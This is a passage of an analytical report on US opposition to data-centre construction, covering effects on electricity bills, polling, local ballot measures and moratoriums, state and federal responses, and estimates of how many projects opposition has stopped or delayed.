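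The Manhattan Project is a particularly poor guide to public consent because the public did not know about it. Stine says congressional leaders gave the War Department essentially unlimited funds in 1944 while uninformed about the project. The project cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times the original estimate. Apollo was public, and NASA's funding peaked in fiscal 1966, three years before the first Moon landing.

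Government money would also buy less new compute than these comparisons imply. A government that entered the market today would compete with companies for the same chips and power. Unless suppliers could expand quickly, its purchases would raise prices, and some of the compute it bought would otherwise have gone to private buyers.

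## What data centres cost the public, and how opposition becomes law

The cost of tax breaks and loan guarantees falls on government budgets, which few people follow closely. People are more likely to notice a higher electricity bill. A data centre can raise bills even for households that have never paid for an AI service, although researchers disagree about how often this happens and by how much.

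### How a data centre changes other people's bills

In much of the United States, power stations sell electricity in a wholesale market. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers first, and the most expensive offer it accepts sets the price for all of them. A large new customer can therefore raise the price of electricity for everyone else.

Suppose a region uses 10 gigawatts around the clock at $40 per megawatt-hour. A 1-gigawatt data centre opens, the operator has to call on a costlier power station, and the price rises to $44. The existing customers use 87.6 million megawatt-hours a year, so together they pay an extra:

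87.6 million × $4 ≈ $350 million a year

A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $43 more a year if its utility passed on the whole increase.

Some markets also pay power stations in advance for promising to be available when demand peaks. These capacity payments can jump when demand grows quickly, because new power stations take years to build.

Utilities also have to build lines and substations. A state utility commission lets them recover the cost, plus a profit, and decides how to divide it among households, businesses and large industrial users. Here a new customer can lower other people's bills. Suppose the region's grid costs $1 billion a year, or $100 million for each of its 10 gigawatts, and the commission divides the cost evenly by usage. If the data centre adds $60 million a year of new grid costs, the average falls to:

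1,060/11 ≈ $96 million per gigawatt

The existing customers save about $36 million in total. If the data centre adds $150 million instead, the average rises to about $105 million and the existing customers pay about $45 million more. They break even if it adds $100 million, the old average. A data centre that uses spare room on the grid can therefore reduce other customers' grid costs, while one that needs a lot of new equipment raises them.

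### Estimates of the effect

The strongest evidence of a large effect comes from PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market for 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio, and the District of Columbia. Its capacity price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day to about $270 for the year beginning in June 2025, and rose further in later auctions. Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor, estimated that data centres accounted for $23.1 billion of the $47.2 billion that three auctions will cost customers up to May 2028. The $23.1 billion works out to about $115 a year for each of the region's 67 million residents, though businesses, including the data centres themselves, pay much of it.

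The estimate includes data centres that utilities expect but nobody has built yet. Some may never open, but customers would still have paid for the capacity.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reached a very different result in 2025. They compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more, probably because more customers were sharing the fixed costs of the grid. But their data end before PJM's higher capacity prices reached customers, and a state with spare power stations in 2020 could be short of them now.

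A December 2024 study by the Virginia legislature's research agency fits both results. It found that data centres were paying their share under existing rates, but estimated that the power stations and lines needed for further growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

Many of the figures campaigners use don't isolate the effect of data centres. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, report that the average Ohio energy bill rose 34% between 2022 and 2026, but fuel prices, storm repairs and general inflation could explain part of that rise. They also cite an estimate specific to data centres, that a one-gigawatt facility in Michigan could raise prices by 5% to 10% if regulators did nothing to protect ratepayers.

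Tom Howard, who runs a Missouri electric cooperative with some 13,000 members, spoke in favour of a proposed data centre. He told county commissioners that rates would rise anyway, but would rise less with the data centre on the system (KBIA, *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center*, 2026). He could be right, because the data centre would share the grid's costs with existing customers.

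Data centres probably have little effect on electricity bills where the grid has spare capacity, but a large effect where supply is short. Shortages are becoming more common as companies build data centres faster than utilities can expand supply.

### Charging large users separately

If a data centre uses less power than it asked for, other customers may have to pay for the lines the utility has already built to serve it. Special tariffs for large users are meant to prevent this.

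In July 2025, Ohio's regulators approved a payment rule for new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio. For up to 12 years, those above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve. A company that reserves 100 megawatts but uses 60 pays for 85. AEP Ohio said that connection requests fell from 30 gigawatts to 13 after the rule took effect, so more than half of the earlier demand had come from developers who were unwilling to commit to these payments.

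Such a tariff covers the cost of equipment a utility builds for its customer. It does much less to limit wholesale prices, which depend on demand across a whole region. In the first example, the other customers would still pay the extra $350 million even if the data centre had paid for every new power line. To avoid that, the company would also have to add new power stations or use less electricity when supply is tight.

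The industry has begun to make similar promises. Shortly after the November elections, a group whose members include Digital Realty, QTS and Vantage published a "Good Actor Pledge" to cover their own power costs and help the grid (WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026)).

### What the polls measure

Every pollster that repeated its question found that opposition to data centres had risen. Change Research, a polling company, found that support for data centres in voters' local area fell from 51% in March 2025 to about 25% in April 2026 (*Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, 2026). Heatmap, an energy and climate news outlet, first found 43% in favour and 42% against (Gizmodo, *Americans are starting to really hate data centers*). A year later, 75% were opposed (NationofChange, *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their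 home*, 2026).

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* sampled adults instead of registered voters.

| Pollster | Latest sample | Site in the question | Opposed earlier | Opposed in latest poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | About 1,000 adults, March 2026 | AI data centre in the local area | First time asked | 71% |
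| Change Research | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Local area | 26% (March 2025) | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adult citizens, June–July 2026 | Their area | 49% (March 2026) | 61% |
| Heatmap | 2,045 registered voters, August 2026 | Near where they live | 42% (August 2025) | 75% |

The exact level of opposition is uncertain. In March 2026 Gallup found 71% opposed and Annenberg 49%, although both asked adults about their own area. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, reports an even lower figure for August, with 46% against and 26% in favour. The other 28% took neither side, whereas almost everyone in Gallup's poll chose one, so some of the difference probably comes from how easily people could avoid taking a side. The trend is more reliable, because all three pollsters in the table that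 repeated their question found a large rise in opposition.

Gallup worded its question about data centres like one it has asked about nuclear power plants since 2001. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area. The highest opposition to nuclear plants Gallup has recorded is 63%.

### Near home, or anywhere

In an April 2026 Change Research poll, 53% of voters opposed building data centres nationally, 65% opposed it locally, and 73% to 74% opposed it near their own homes. If everyone who opposed national construction also opposed local construction, then most local opponents objected to both, and about 12% of voters objected only to local construction. Companies could satisfy that 12% by choosing other sites.

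National opposition to data centres was 14% in March 2025. An ABC News poll after the midterms found 66% opposed nationally and 72% opposed locally (American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026)). The thermostatic model of public opinion requires people to have a view on the national total, and many now do.

It is less clear how much of this is opposition to AI. Change Research gave some voters a description of data centres that mentioned AI and others one that didn't. National opposition was 55% in the first group and 51% in the second, and local opposition barely differed. Annenberg found that opposition to local sites rose 12 points in four months while views on regulating AI stayed the same, so growing dislike of AI can't easily explain the rise.

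Other evidence links attitudes to data centres with attitudes to AI. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* describes a July experiment with 1,991 adults that compared data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. People seemed to judge the other facilities on their own costs and benefits, but they judged data centres partly by what they thought of the AI industry. Slides by the polling firm Public First (2026) show that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centres. Both sets of findings can be true if attitudes to AI affect who objects and news about actual projects affects how many people object.

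Distance from a data centre explains little of the opposition. Only 8% of people know that they live near one, though the Pew Research Center puts 38% of Americans within five miles of one, according to Fortune's *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle* (2026).

Energy bills matter to opponents, but perhaps less than politicians assume. In a December 2025 Change Research poll, 88% of voters were at least somewhat concerned about data centres' effect on energy prices. In late May 2026, 53% blamed data centres for higher power prices, up from 28% in an earlier Heatmap poll (Meyer 2026, in *The Backlash to the Boom*). But when Gallup asked opponents to give reasons in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and only about one in five mentioned economic costs of any kind. In an August survey of 1,000 adults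 by researchers writing in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 13% distrust of AI and 10% utility costs.

A company that paid the full cost of its electricity would therefore probably win over fewer opponents than the comparison with a war tax suggests. It would still face objections to a data centre's water use, noise and land use, and opposition from people who dislike what the data centre is for.

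### Zoning and local moratoriums

Opponents usually start with zoning, the local rules on what people can build where. Farmland is cheap and plentiful, but a developer who wants to build a data centre on it generally needs permission to change its use. Residents can speak at a hearing on each request, and elected officials vote on it.

In early December 2026, supervisors in Stafford County, Virginia, refused a data centre developer's requests to amend the county's long-term plan, rezone land from agriculture to heavy industry, and permit a substation. It was the first data centre they had denied since they began approving them in 2023 (Eastland (2026), in *Stafford BOS Records First Data Center NO Vote, Denies Potomac Creek Applications*). Their reasons included wetlands and a historic cemetery, and paying more for power would not have resolved those objections.

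Local governments usually adopt a moratorium to give themselves time to write new rules. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction. NationofChange counted more than 530 counties and towns that had restricted or banned data centres. Some of these places had no projects to block. Oregon City, Oregon, had no applications pending when it adopted a 120-day moratorium on November 4, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. The number of moratoriums therefore overstates how much construction they block.

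### The votes of November 3

Residents who can't persuade their council to restrict data centres can sometimes put the question to a vote. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 of the results favoured new limits or requirements (The National Law Review). More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

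In *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, McCauley (2026) gives a wider count for the election site Ballotpedia, covering the year up to November 13, with 46 results for limits and one against. According to an earlier Ballotpedia count (2026), voters had decided four of the six additional measures by August 11, all in favour of limits. The other two must have been on different ballots or outside the narrower definition, so the figures of 40 out of 41 and 46 out of 47 are consistent. Slade and colleagues published a third count, of 47, while some places were still counting votes, and the totals in that count don't agree with one another.

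In both main counts, a result can favour limits without adding a new rule. In Boulder City, Nevada, nearly 71% voted against allowing data centres on a large area of city land, which left the existing rules unchanged.

Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on these local measures, with 77% for restrictions. The places were small, averaging roughly 6,000 votes per measure. The people who got a measure onto the ballot also lived where opposition was already organised, so the results are a weaker guide to national opinion than the polls.

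The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected, by 325 to 105, a proposal to require independent reviews, a public hearing and written findings for large developments (Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The mayor, who opposed the proposal, said it wasn't a simple vote on data centres. The proposal wouldn't have affected the multibillion-dollar facility that Applied Digital was already developing there.

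### What the measures restrict

Many of the limits allow some construction. The National Law Review reports that the most common type, especially in the Midwest, was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts. Kansas voters adopted one of the strictest measures, described in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, had given themselves a say over tax incentives earlier in the year, according to the policy-tracking firm MultiState.

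| Type of limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Power | No data centres of 25 megawatts or more |
| Water | Kansas: 10-year ban on sites using over 100,000 gallons a day, reversible only by public vote |
| Time | Maine: 180-day moratorium |
| Voter consent | Port Washington, Wisconsin: voters must approve tax incentives |
| Conditions | Perry, Ohio: developers who receive tax breaks must meet job and revenue promises and limits on size and noise |

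At the household ratio used for gigawatts, 25 megawatts would serve about 19,000 homes. The 25-megawatt threshold allows an ordinary data centre but rules out a large AI campus, which may draw hundreds of megawatts. The National Law Review notes that critics have questioned whether such thresholds have a clear technical basis. A developer might try to avoid a threshold by splitting a campus into several smaller buildings. The measure in Mandan, North Dakota, which voters will decide on December 15, would prevent this by counting the combined demand of multiple data centres.

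New limits on data centres often don't apply to projects that already have permission. Under the legal doctrine of vested rights, a developer with a final approval can usually finish building under the old rules. The details vary by state, and many states also require the developer to have spent money relying on the approval. A pending application has much weaker protection. New limits therefore tend to affect data centres that would open several years from now, and have little effect on those already under construction.

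Limits on new construction may help the owners of existing sites. The National Law Review notes early commentary that approved capacity is becoming more valuable because the limits reduce competition and could raise rents.

A limit in a city charter is harder to undo than an ordinance, because a council can repeal an ordinance itself but usually needs another public vote to change the charter. Ohio voters approved 12 charter amendments against hyperscale data centres on November 3, WVXU reports.

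### Arkansas, and the votes still to come

In the next vote, on December 1, residents of Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion of bonds for a data centre that Serverfarm is already building (Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The city council had authorised the bonds in July, but opponents forced a referendum with 425 signatures for each of two ordinances. One allowed $50 billion for equipment and improvements, and the other allowed $5 billion for land.

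With bonds of this kind, the local government normally owns the project on paper and leases it to the company. The company's lease payments cover the debt, and it makes agreed payments in place of property tax. McCauley points out that Clarksville was deciding on financing, not directly on whether the data centre would be built. The vote is therefore weak evidence that voters were becoming friendlier to new projects, but it does show that they don't reject every proposal connected with a data centre, particularly when construction has already started.

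Hollis, Maine, votes on December 8 on a 180-day moratorium that would apply to data centres as small as 2,500 square feet. Coweta County, Georgia, votes on January 12 on whether to undo the rezoning for the $17 billion Project Sail and ban all other data centres. More than 11,000 people signed the petition for the Coweta referendum, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center* (2026).

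### State pauses

A developer blocked by a local ban can try the next county, but a statewide pause removes that option. New York adopted the first statewide pause in July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a halt of up to a year on new data centres that can use at least 50 megawatts, while the state writes rules to protect the environment and the grid (Associated Press, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). The state had 30 applications pending.

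In May, Governor Hochul said she wasn't considering an outright moratorium. By the autumn she was campaigning on one, and an August Siena poll found that voters supported it by two to one (WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026)). Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, also supports her approach, because the alternative is a stricter bill that the legislature passed in June. Hochul has since won re-election and has until the end of the year to act on that bill (WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026)).

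In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott paused new connections of data centres to the power grid during an energy audit, according to Slade and colleagues. Developers can keep building during such a pause, but a finished data centre needs its own power station or has to wait for a grid connection. The pause may matter more than New York's because Texas has become one of the main places to build data centres.

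Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded data centres, according to The National Law Review, but attempts at broader limits failed in two other states. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a moratorium, MultiState reports. In Ohio, a proposed constitutional ban on data centres above 25 megawatts needed about 413,000 valid signatures by July 1 (Ohio State University Farm Office, 2026). It didn't qualify for the 2026 ballot but may return.

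### The candidates who promised limits

Several winners in November want to go further. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in Texas, promised an immediate moratorium on new approvals and construction. The Insider reports that after winning she repeated that building should stop until the state passes laws to protect residents. Ruddock reports that Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine have also called for pauses. Pingree will replace the governor who vetoed a pause in Maine. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who supported a federal moratorium.

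None of the newly elected governors had taken office by early December, so they could not yet act on these promises. It is unclear how much a governor could stop without the legislature. Hochul used an executive order, but governors' powers over land and electricity differ by state.

Georgia's utility commission may have a more direct effect on electricity bills. Democrats won a third seat on the five-member commission, giving them their first majority since 1996. The commission decides how the state's main utility divides its costs among customers, so the new majority could make data centres pay more without a new law.

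The elections are only weak evidence that voters put data centres first. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 2% of likely voters in New York called data centres the most important issue in the governor's race, compared with 22% for the economy and 19% for the cost of living. The researchers in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics, but that doesn't show that data centres changed anyone's vote. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a *Newsweek* analysis in which the strongest supporters of faster construction were the lawmakers most likely to lose, but it was a bad year for Republicans generally.

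Politicians may act on the results anyway, since few will want to risk losing a close race over the issue. Jonathan Davidson, a lawyer at WilmerHale and former chief of staff to two senators, expects some governments to replace broad pauses with more specific rules that let projects go ahead if they meet certain conditions (WilmerHale's *Data Centers And The 2026 Midterms* (2026)).

### How Washington has responded

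The Trump administration has tried to give developers a way around local opposition by opening federal land, where city and county zoning has much less force. In May, Boulder City's planning commission recommended rejecting a proposed data centre on city land. The company behind it had also asked the Bureau of Land Management to let it replace a planned solar farm on nearby federal land with a data centre. The bureau agreed in June without a new environmental review (KVNF's *Trump Administration Pushes Data Centers on Public Land* (2026), an opinion piece). An appeals board in the bureau's parent department halted the approval in September, and the decision went back to the bureau for further review in October. The project could still go ahead, but turning to federal land has so far saved it little time.

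The Energy Department has also chosen four of its own sites for possible private data centres, and a company wants roughly 9,000 acres of federal land in Utah. A July 2025 executive order tells agencies to speed up permits. None of this overrides a state moratorium on building data centres on private land. A Commerce Department adviser said in November that his agency had explored data centre guidance that states could ignore (Saxena (2026), in *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States*). An AT&T executive at the same event favoured federal permitting rules that would override conflicting state rules, which would require a much more contentious decision in Washington.

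Days after the elections, Trump also threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad. Such penalties would leave companies facing limits at home with fewer places to build, which would strengthen the local opposition he wants to overcome.

Congress has focused on who pays. The Ratepayer Protection Act would make state utility commissions hold hearings and consider standards for charging data centres, but wouldn't make them adopt any. A stricter permitting bill, which cleared a procedural vote in the Senate on November 9, would require data centres to pay the full cost of the transmission upgrades they need. Like AEP Ohio's tariff, it wouldn't address wholesale prices.

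Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and at least a dozen Democrats have proposed or endorsed bills to ban data centres on public land. Catherine Cortez Masto, who will lead the Senate's energy committee, says she is working on legislation. But the party will have only 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to advance there, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds. A national moratorium is therefore very unlikely while Trump is president, and the strongest limits will probably keep coming from states, counties and towns.

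## How much construction opposition has stopped

Several groups count the data centres that local opposition has stopped, and their totals can differ by a factor of two. For the third quarter of 2026, one total is about $130 billion and another is $64 billion. The groups define a stopped project differently, and neither total measures how much less companies will build.

### What each group counts

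Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts projects that opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* reports at least 75 such projects in the first quarter, worth about $130 billion. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the second-quarter figure as 45 projects worth $68 billion, more than half of the large projects the group began tracking that quarter.

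Many of these projects may still go ahead. In an earlier Data Center Watch count, opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion (Exponent, 2025). If the same proportions held in the first half of 2026, opponents would have blocked about $56 billion of the $198 billion total.

Heatmap's data service, Heatmap Pro, counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition. It found at least $260 billion in cancelled projects in the first nine months of 2026, about half of it in the third quarter, according to Random Lengths News (2026). That leaves about $130 billion for the first half of the year, more than twice the $56 billion estimate. Heatmap may cover more projects, or opponents may now succeed more often. About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. In 2025, at least 25 of nearly 100 contested projects were cancelled,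 according to Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*.

The $64 billion figure comes from Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct. Relae counted 16 projects that community opposition stopped in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and used zoning bans against four, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*). Data Center Watch's earlier count, which covered May 2024 to March 2025, coincidentally also came to $64 billion.

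Relae's stricter rules probably explain much of the gap with Heatmap. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Relae counts only projects that would draw at least 100 megawatts or that the developer describes as serving AI. Opposition must also have directly caused the failure, which excludes projects that failed because they couldn't get a grid connection. A few very large projects could also account for the difference. Relae's 16 projects average $4 billion, but four at $16 billion each would nearly close the gap.

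Industrial Info, a market research firm, counts delays and cancellations from any cause among projects due to start construction between 2025 and 2027.

| Group | What it counts | Period | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed by local opposition | First quarter of 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed by local opposition | Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
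| Heatmap Pro | Cancelled after local opposition | January to September 2026 | | At least $260 billion |
| Relae | Large or AI projects stopped by opposition | Third quarter of 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |
| Industrial Info | Delayed or cancelled for any reason | Construction due in 2025–27 | 186 | $97.7 billion |

Industrial Info counts by far the most projects, but its dollar total is fairly low because the projects average only about $525 million. It probably includes many small data centres that the other groups leave out.

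### Why the totals can't come off capex

Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) lists the second-quarter figure alongside $745 billion of expected capex for 2026. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading because an announced value covers everything a developer hopes to spend over many years. A $12 billion campus that takes six years to build and equip would add about $2 billion a year to capex. If a county rejects it before construction starts, capex that year may not change at all.

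The values also cover different things, since some include the servers and others only the building. If servers and networking make up 65% of spending, as they do at Alphabet, the same campus could appear as $10 billion or $3.5 billion. Gutierrez lists an Amazon project in Warrenton, Virginia, at $39 million, which was the price of the land alone.

Random Lengths News reports that only about 60% of developers disclose a project's value, so Heatmap considers its total an undercount. If the other developers' projects were the same size on average, the total would rise from $260 billion to about $433 billion. Those projects could well be smaller, since developers are least likely to name a figure early, when plans are vague. The total also omits some projects stalled by the statewide pauses in Texas and New York.

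Other projects were never likely to be built. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026), Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros of the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that most cancelled projects had no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. In April, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 gigawatts as phantom demand from data centres.

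Developers can also apply in several places for a single project. If a company applies in five counties to build one $10 billion campus, and four refuse and the fifth agrees, a tracker could record $40 billion of cancellations even though the company built everything it wanted.

A stopped project can also come back. Of the 46 projects Relae had recorded by May 2026, Gutierrez classifies 14 as stalled and three as withdrawn and revised. In September 2025, Google withdrew its proposal for a data centre of about $1 billion in Indianapolis minutes before the council's vote. Withdrawing allowed it to apply again after three months, instead of the year it would have had to wait after a denial.

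### Capacity stopped and capacity built

Power capacity is a better measure than announced value, because it doesn't depend on whether a developer counted the servers in that value. But developers have disclosed the capacity of few cancelled projects, and the figures for new capacity include both finished buildings and signed leases.

| | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Cancelled after opposition, US, 2025 (Heatmap Pro) | At least 4.7 |
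| Stopped or stalled by opposition, US, January 2024 to May 2026 (Relae, 15 of 46 projects) | 8.2 |
| Leased in North America, third quarter of 2026 (datacenterHawk) | 13.5 |
| Increase in capacity owned by hyperscalers, worldwide, 2025 to 2026 (datacenterHawk) | 9 |

The 2025 figure comes from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), and the datacenterHawk figures come from InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026), a Greek news report. Leasing here means colocation, or renting space in someone else's data centre.

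Companies in North America leased more capacity in one quarter than Relae's 15 projects would have provided in total. If the 31 projects without a capacity figure were the same size on average, the total would be about 25 gigawatts, or nearly two quarters of leasing. But some of the leased buildings aren't finished, and opponents or shortages could still delay them.

The increase in hyperscaler-owned capacity is the closest of these figures to a measure of completed construction, but it leaves out rented buildings, which now provide more of the hyperscalers' capacity than buildings they own. Built and pre-leased colocation capacity worldwide grew from 51 gigawatts in 2025 to 77 by the third quarter of 2026, but that total includes unfinished buildings.

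Knuhtsen and colleagues found that opposition had almost no effect on the capacity that would open in 2026. In the six months to June, they changed their forecast of hyperscalers' own North American capacity at the end of the year by about 1%, and their colocation forecast by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has an interest in presenting them as reliable.

Even if the forecasts are right, they are weak evidence about later years. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that it can take more than four years to go from buying land to delivering a data centre. Most of the projects that opponents stopped in 2026 would therefore have opened in 2028 or later. The forecasts also predate the third quarter, when Heatmap recorded about half of the year's cancellations.

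### Opposition and shortages

Many data centres are late for reasons other than local opposition. The data firm Sightline Climate estimated early in the year that 30% to 50% of the US data centres planned for 2026 would be late or cancelled. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) attributes the delays mainly to a lack of power and of electrical equipment such as transformers. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* also cites a shortage of chips, and reports that about 5 of the 12 to 16 gigawatts planned are under construction.

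Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute these figures. Their satellite images show that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. They think Sightline mostly tracked large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to fall behind schedule.

But they also describe serious delays that involved no local opposition. In New Jersey, the developer for the neocloud Nebius planned to finish its first 50-megawatt building in four months. It took 10 or 11 months because suppliers delivered late and the cooling and electrical systems took much longer to install than the shell took to build. At a Core Scientific site in Denton, Texas, the causes of delay included permits, bad weather and a redesign for new Nvidia chips.

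Delays are hard to attribute when a project has several problems, because a data centre can open only when its slowest requirement is ready. Suppose a site needs 12 months for permits and 24 for a transformer. If opponents add 10 months to the permits, the site still opens after 24 months. If they add 18 months, it opens after 30, six months late. A tracker could record a delay in both cases, even though opposition delayed the opening only in the second.

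Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* acknowledges that it is too simple to attribute delays to opposition alone, since utilities, incentives and market conditions also matter. But opposition may be becoming more important relative to the other causes, as some executives told The Information that they now worry more about local communities than about power.

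Finished data centres with power are scarce. The share of colocation capacity without a tenant fell from 3.5% to 1.8% in a year, according to InfoCom. If chips were the only bottleneck, finished buildings would be standing empty, and a company that lost a site could put its chips in one of them. With so little spare capacity, losing a site that was close to completion could reduce the amount of compute in use.

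### Whether projects move

CoreWeave's Michael Intrator argues that bans only move data centres and perhaps make them more expensive. He has an interest in saying so because his company needs sites. But Professor Aldrich of Northeastern University, quoted in the university's *Economist Snapshot*, agrees that developers relocate instead of giving up when they face organised resistance.

Fortune (2026) reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began there weeks later. A tracker that listed the project as blocked after the vote and never updated the entry would overstate the vote's effect by $16 billion.

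Opponents stopped the $1.5 billion Mayberry project in San Marcos, Texas. The city's planning commission rejected it in March 2025, and in August it failed to win the large majority it needed on the city council. The developer came back with stricter promises on water use, but the council refused again in February 2026.

Two months later, the county approved a San Marcos project worth more than $10 billion from another developer, CloudBurst, which had already broken ground on the first 50 megawatts. CloudBurst announced its project in early 2025, before Mayberry's first rejection, so this isn't a case of relocation. But it shows that a refusal may have little effect on total construction in an area when another local government can approve a much bigger project.

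Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico was delayed much longer. Its developers wanted to power it with two groups of on-site gas turbines, each emitting just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State officials calculated that the groups could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After about 7,155 public comments, the state ordered a hearing and moved its decision from April 2026 to July.

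In April, Oracle replaced the turbines with fuel cells that would emit about 37 tons. The fuel cells still needed gas, but the state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land. Federal regulators opened a full review of the pipeline in May. The campus was due to be operating in late 2026, according to the published schedule, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect it to have no power until 2029.

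Opponents slowed each step, but the delay of two years or more also came from the developers' choice of a site without a gas pipeline and a design that barely met the pollution limit.

The cost of a delay depends on how much the developer has already spent. At 7%, the yield on Oracle's notes in November, a two-year delay adds about $140 million of interest for every $1 billion spent before the delay. A developer that has only an option to buy land loses very little, which is one reason early-stage cancellations are so common.

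The New Mexico project also shows the limits of moving to a site with its own power, which can avoid the queue for a grid connection and objections about household bills but requires pollution permits and attracts new opponents. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, the developer Balico wanted to build a 3,500-megawatt gas plant beside its data centres. Three days before the county's vote, an environmental law group released a Harvard study estimating that the plant would cause $625 million in health costs. Withdrawing the application would have made it easier for Balico to try again, but the supervisors voted not to allow that and then rejected the project 6–1.

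Building elsewhere in the United States is also becoming harder. TechSpot reports that Data Center Watch has identified 843 opposition groups across every state except Hawaii. Fortune (2026) describes projects spreading from established markets such as Northern Virginia to rural areas, where residents have little experience of large data centres and public meetings become heated.

Companies may instead look for places that are less able to resist. Gutierrez found that only two of the 46 stopped projects were in areas that met the federal threshold for a high concentration of low-income residents. That could mean poorer communities lose more often, or that developers propose fewer projects there.

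There is little sign so far of a large move abroad. In the third quarter of 2026, North America had about 74% of the capacity leased worldwide, and three of the four busiest markets were in Texas. Leasing grew proportionally faster in other regions, but from a much lower base. In Europe, the Nordic countries took 49% of leasing in the first nine months of the year, compared with 23% for the traditional hubs around Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. Cheaper and more plentiful power could explain that shift even if local opposition played no part.

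Some developers fight local restrictions instead of moving. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that AI companies have begun suing over them. If they win, a project can go ahead at its original site, delayed by the length of the case.

### What companies would have built without the opposition

A rough estimate of lost construction needs the announced value of the cancelled projects (V), the share that companies would have built without opposition (p), and the share of that construction that moves elsewhere (m):

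Lost construction = V × p × (1 − m)

Heatmap's $260 billion can serve as V. For p, the research firm Bernstein considers about 35% of planned US data centres realistic, according to CNews' *ИИ-бум на $10 трлн «дал трещину». Отменено строительство 47 ЦОДов* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* report. Nobody has measured m. If half of the construction moves, the loss is:

$260 billion × 0.35 × 0.5 ≈ $46 billion

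Spread evenly over five years, that is about $9 billion a year, or 1.3% of the four biggest spenders' 2026 capex. Other assumptions give different annual losses, in billions of dollars:

| Share companies would have built | None moves | Half moves | 80% moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 70% | 36 | 18 | 7 |
| 100% | 52 | 26 | 10 |

Even the largest figure is about 7% of the four companies' capex. The true loss could be higher, because many projects have no announced value. The 35% may also be too low for this purpose if Bernstein had already marked projects down because of local opposition. But the projects that opponents defeat may be weaker than average, if developers fight harder for projects that already have a customer and equipment on order.

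The losses would grow if cancellations continued, because each year's cancelled projects would reduce spending for several years afterwards. At the third quarter's rate, opponents would stop $520 billion of announced projects a year. If 35% of that total were realistic and half of that construction moved elsewhere, the cancellations would reduce annual spending by about $91 billion after five years, equal to 13% of the four companies' 2026 capex. If so many places refused data centres that only a fifth of the construction could move, the reduction would be about $146 billion a year.

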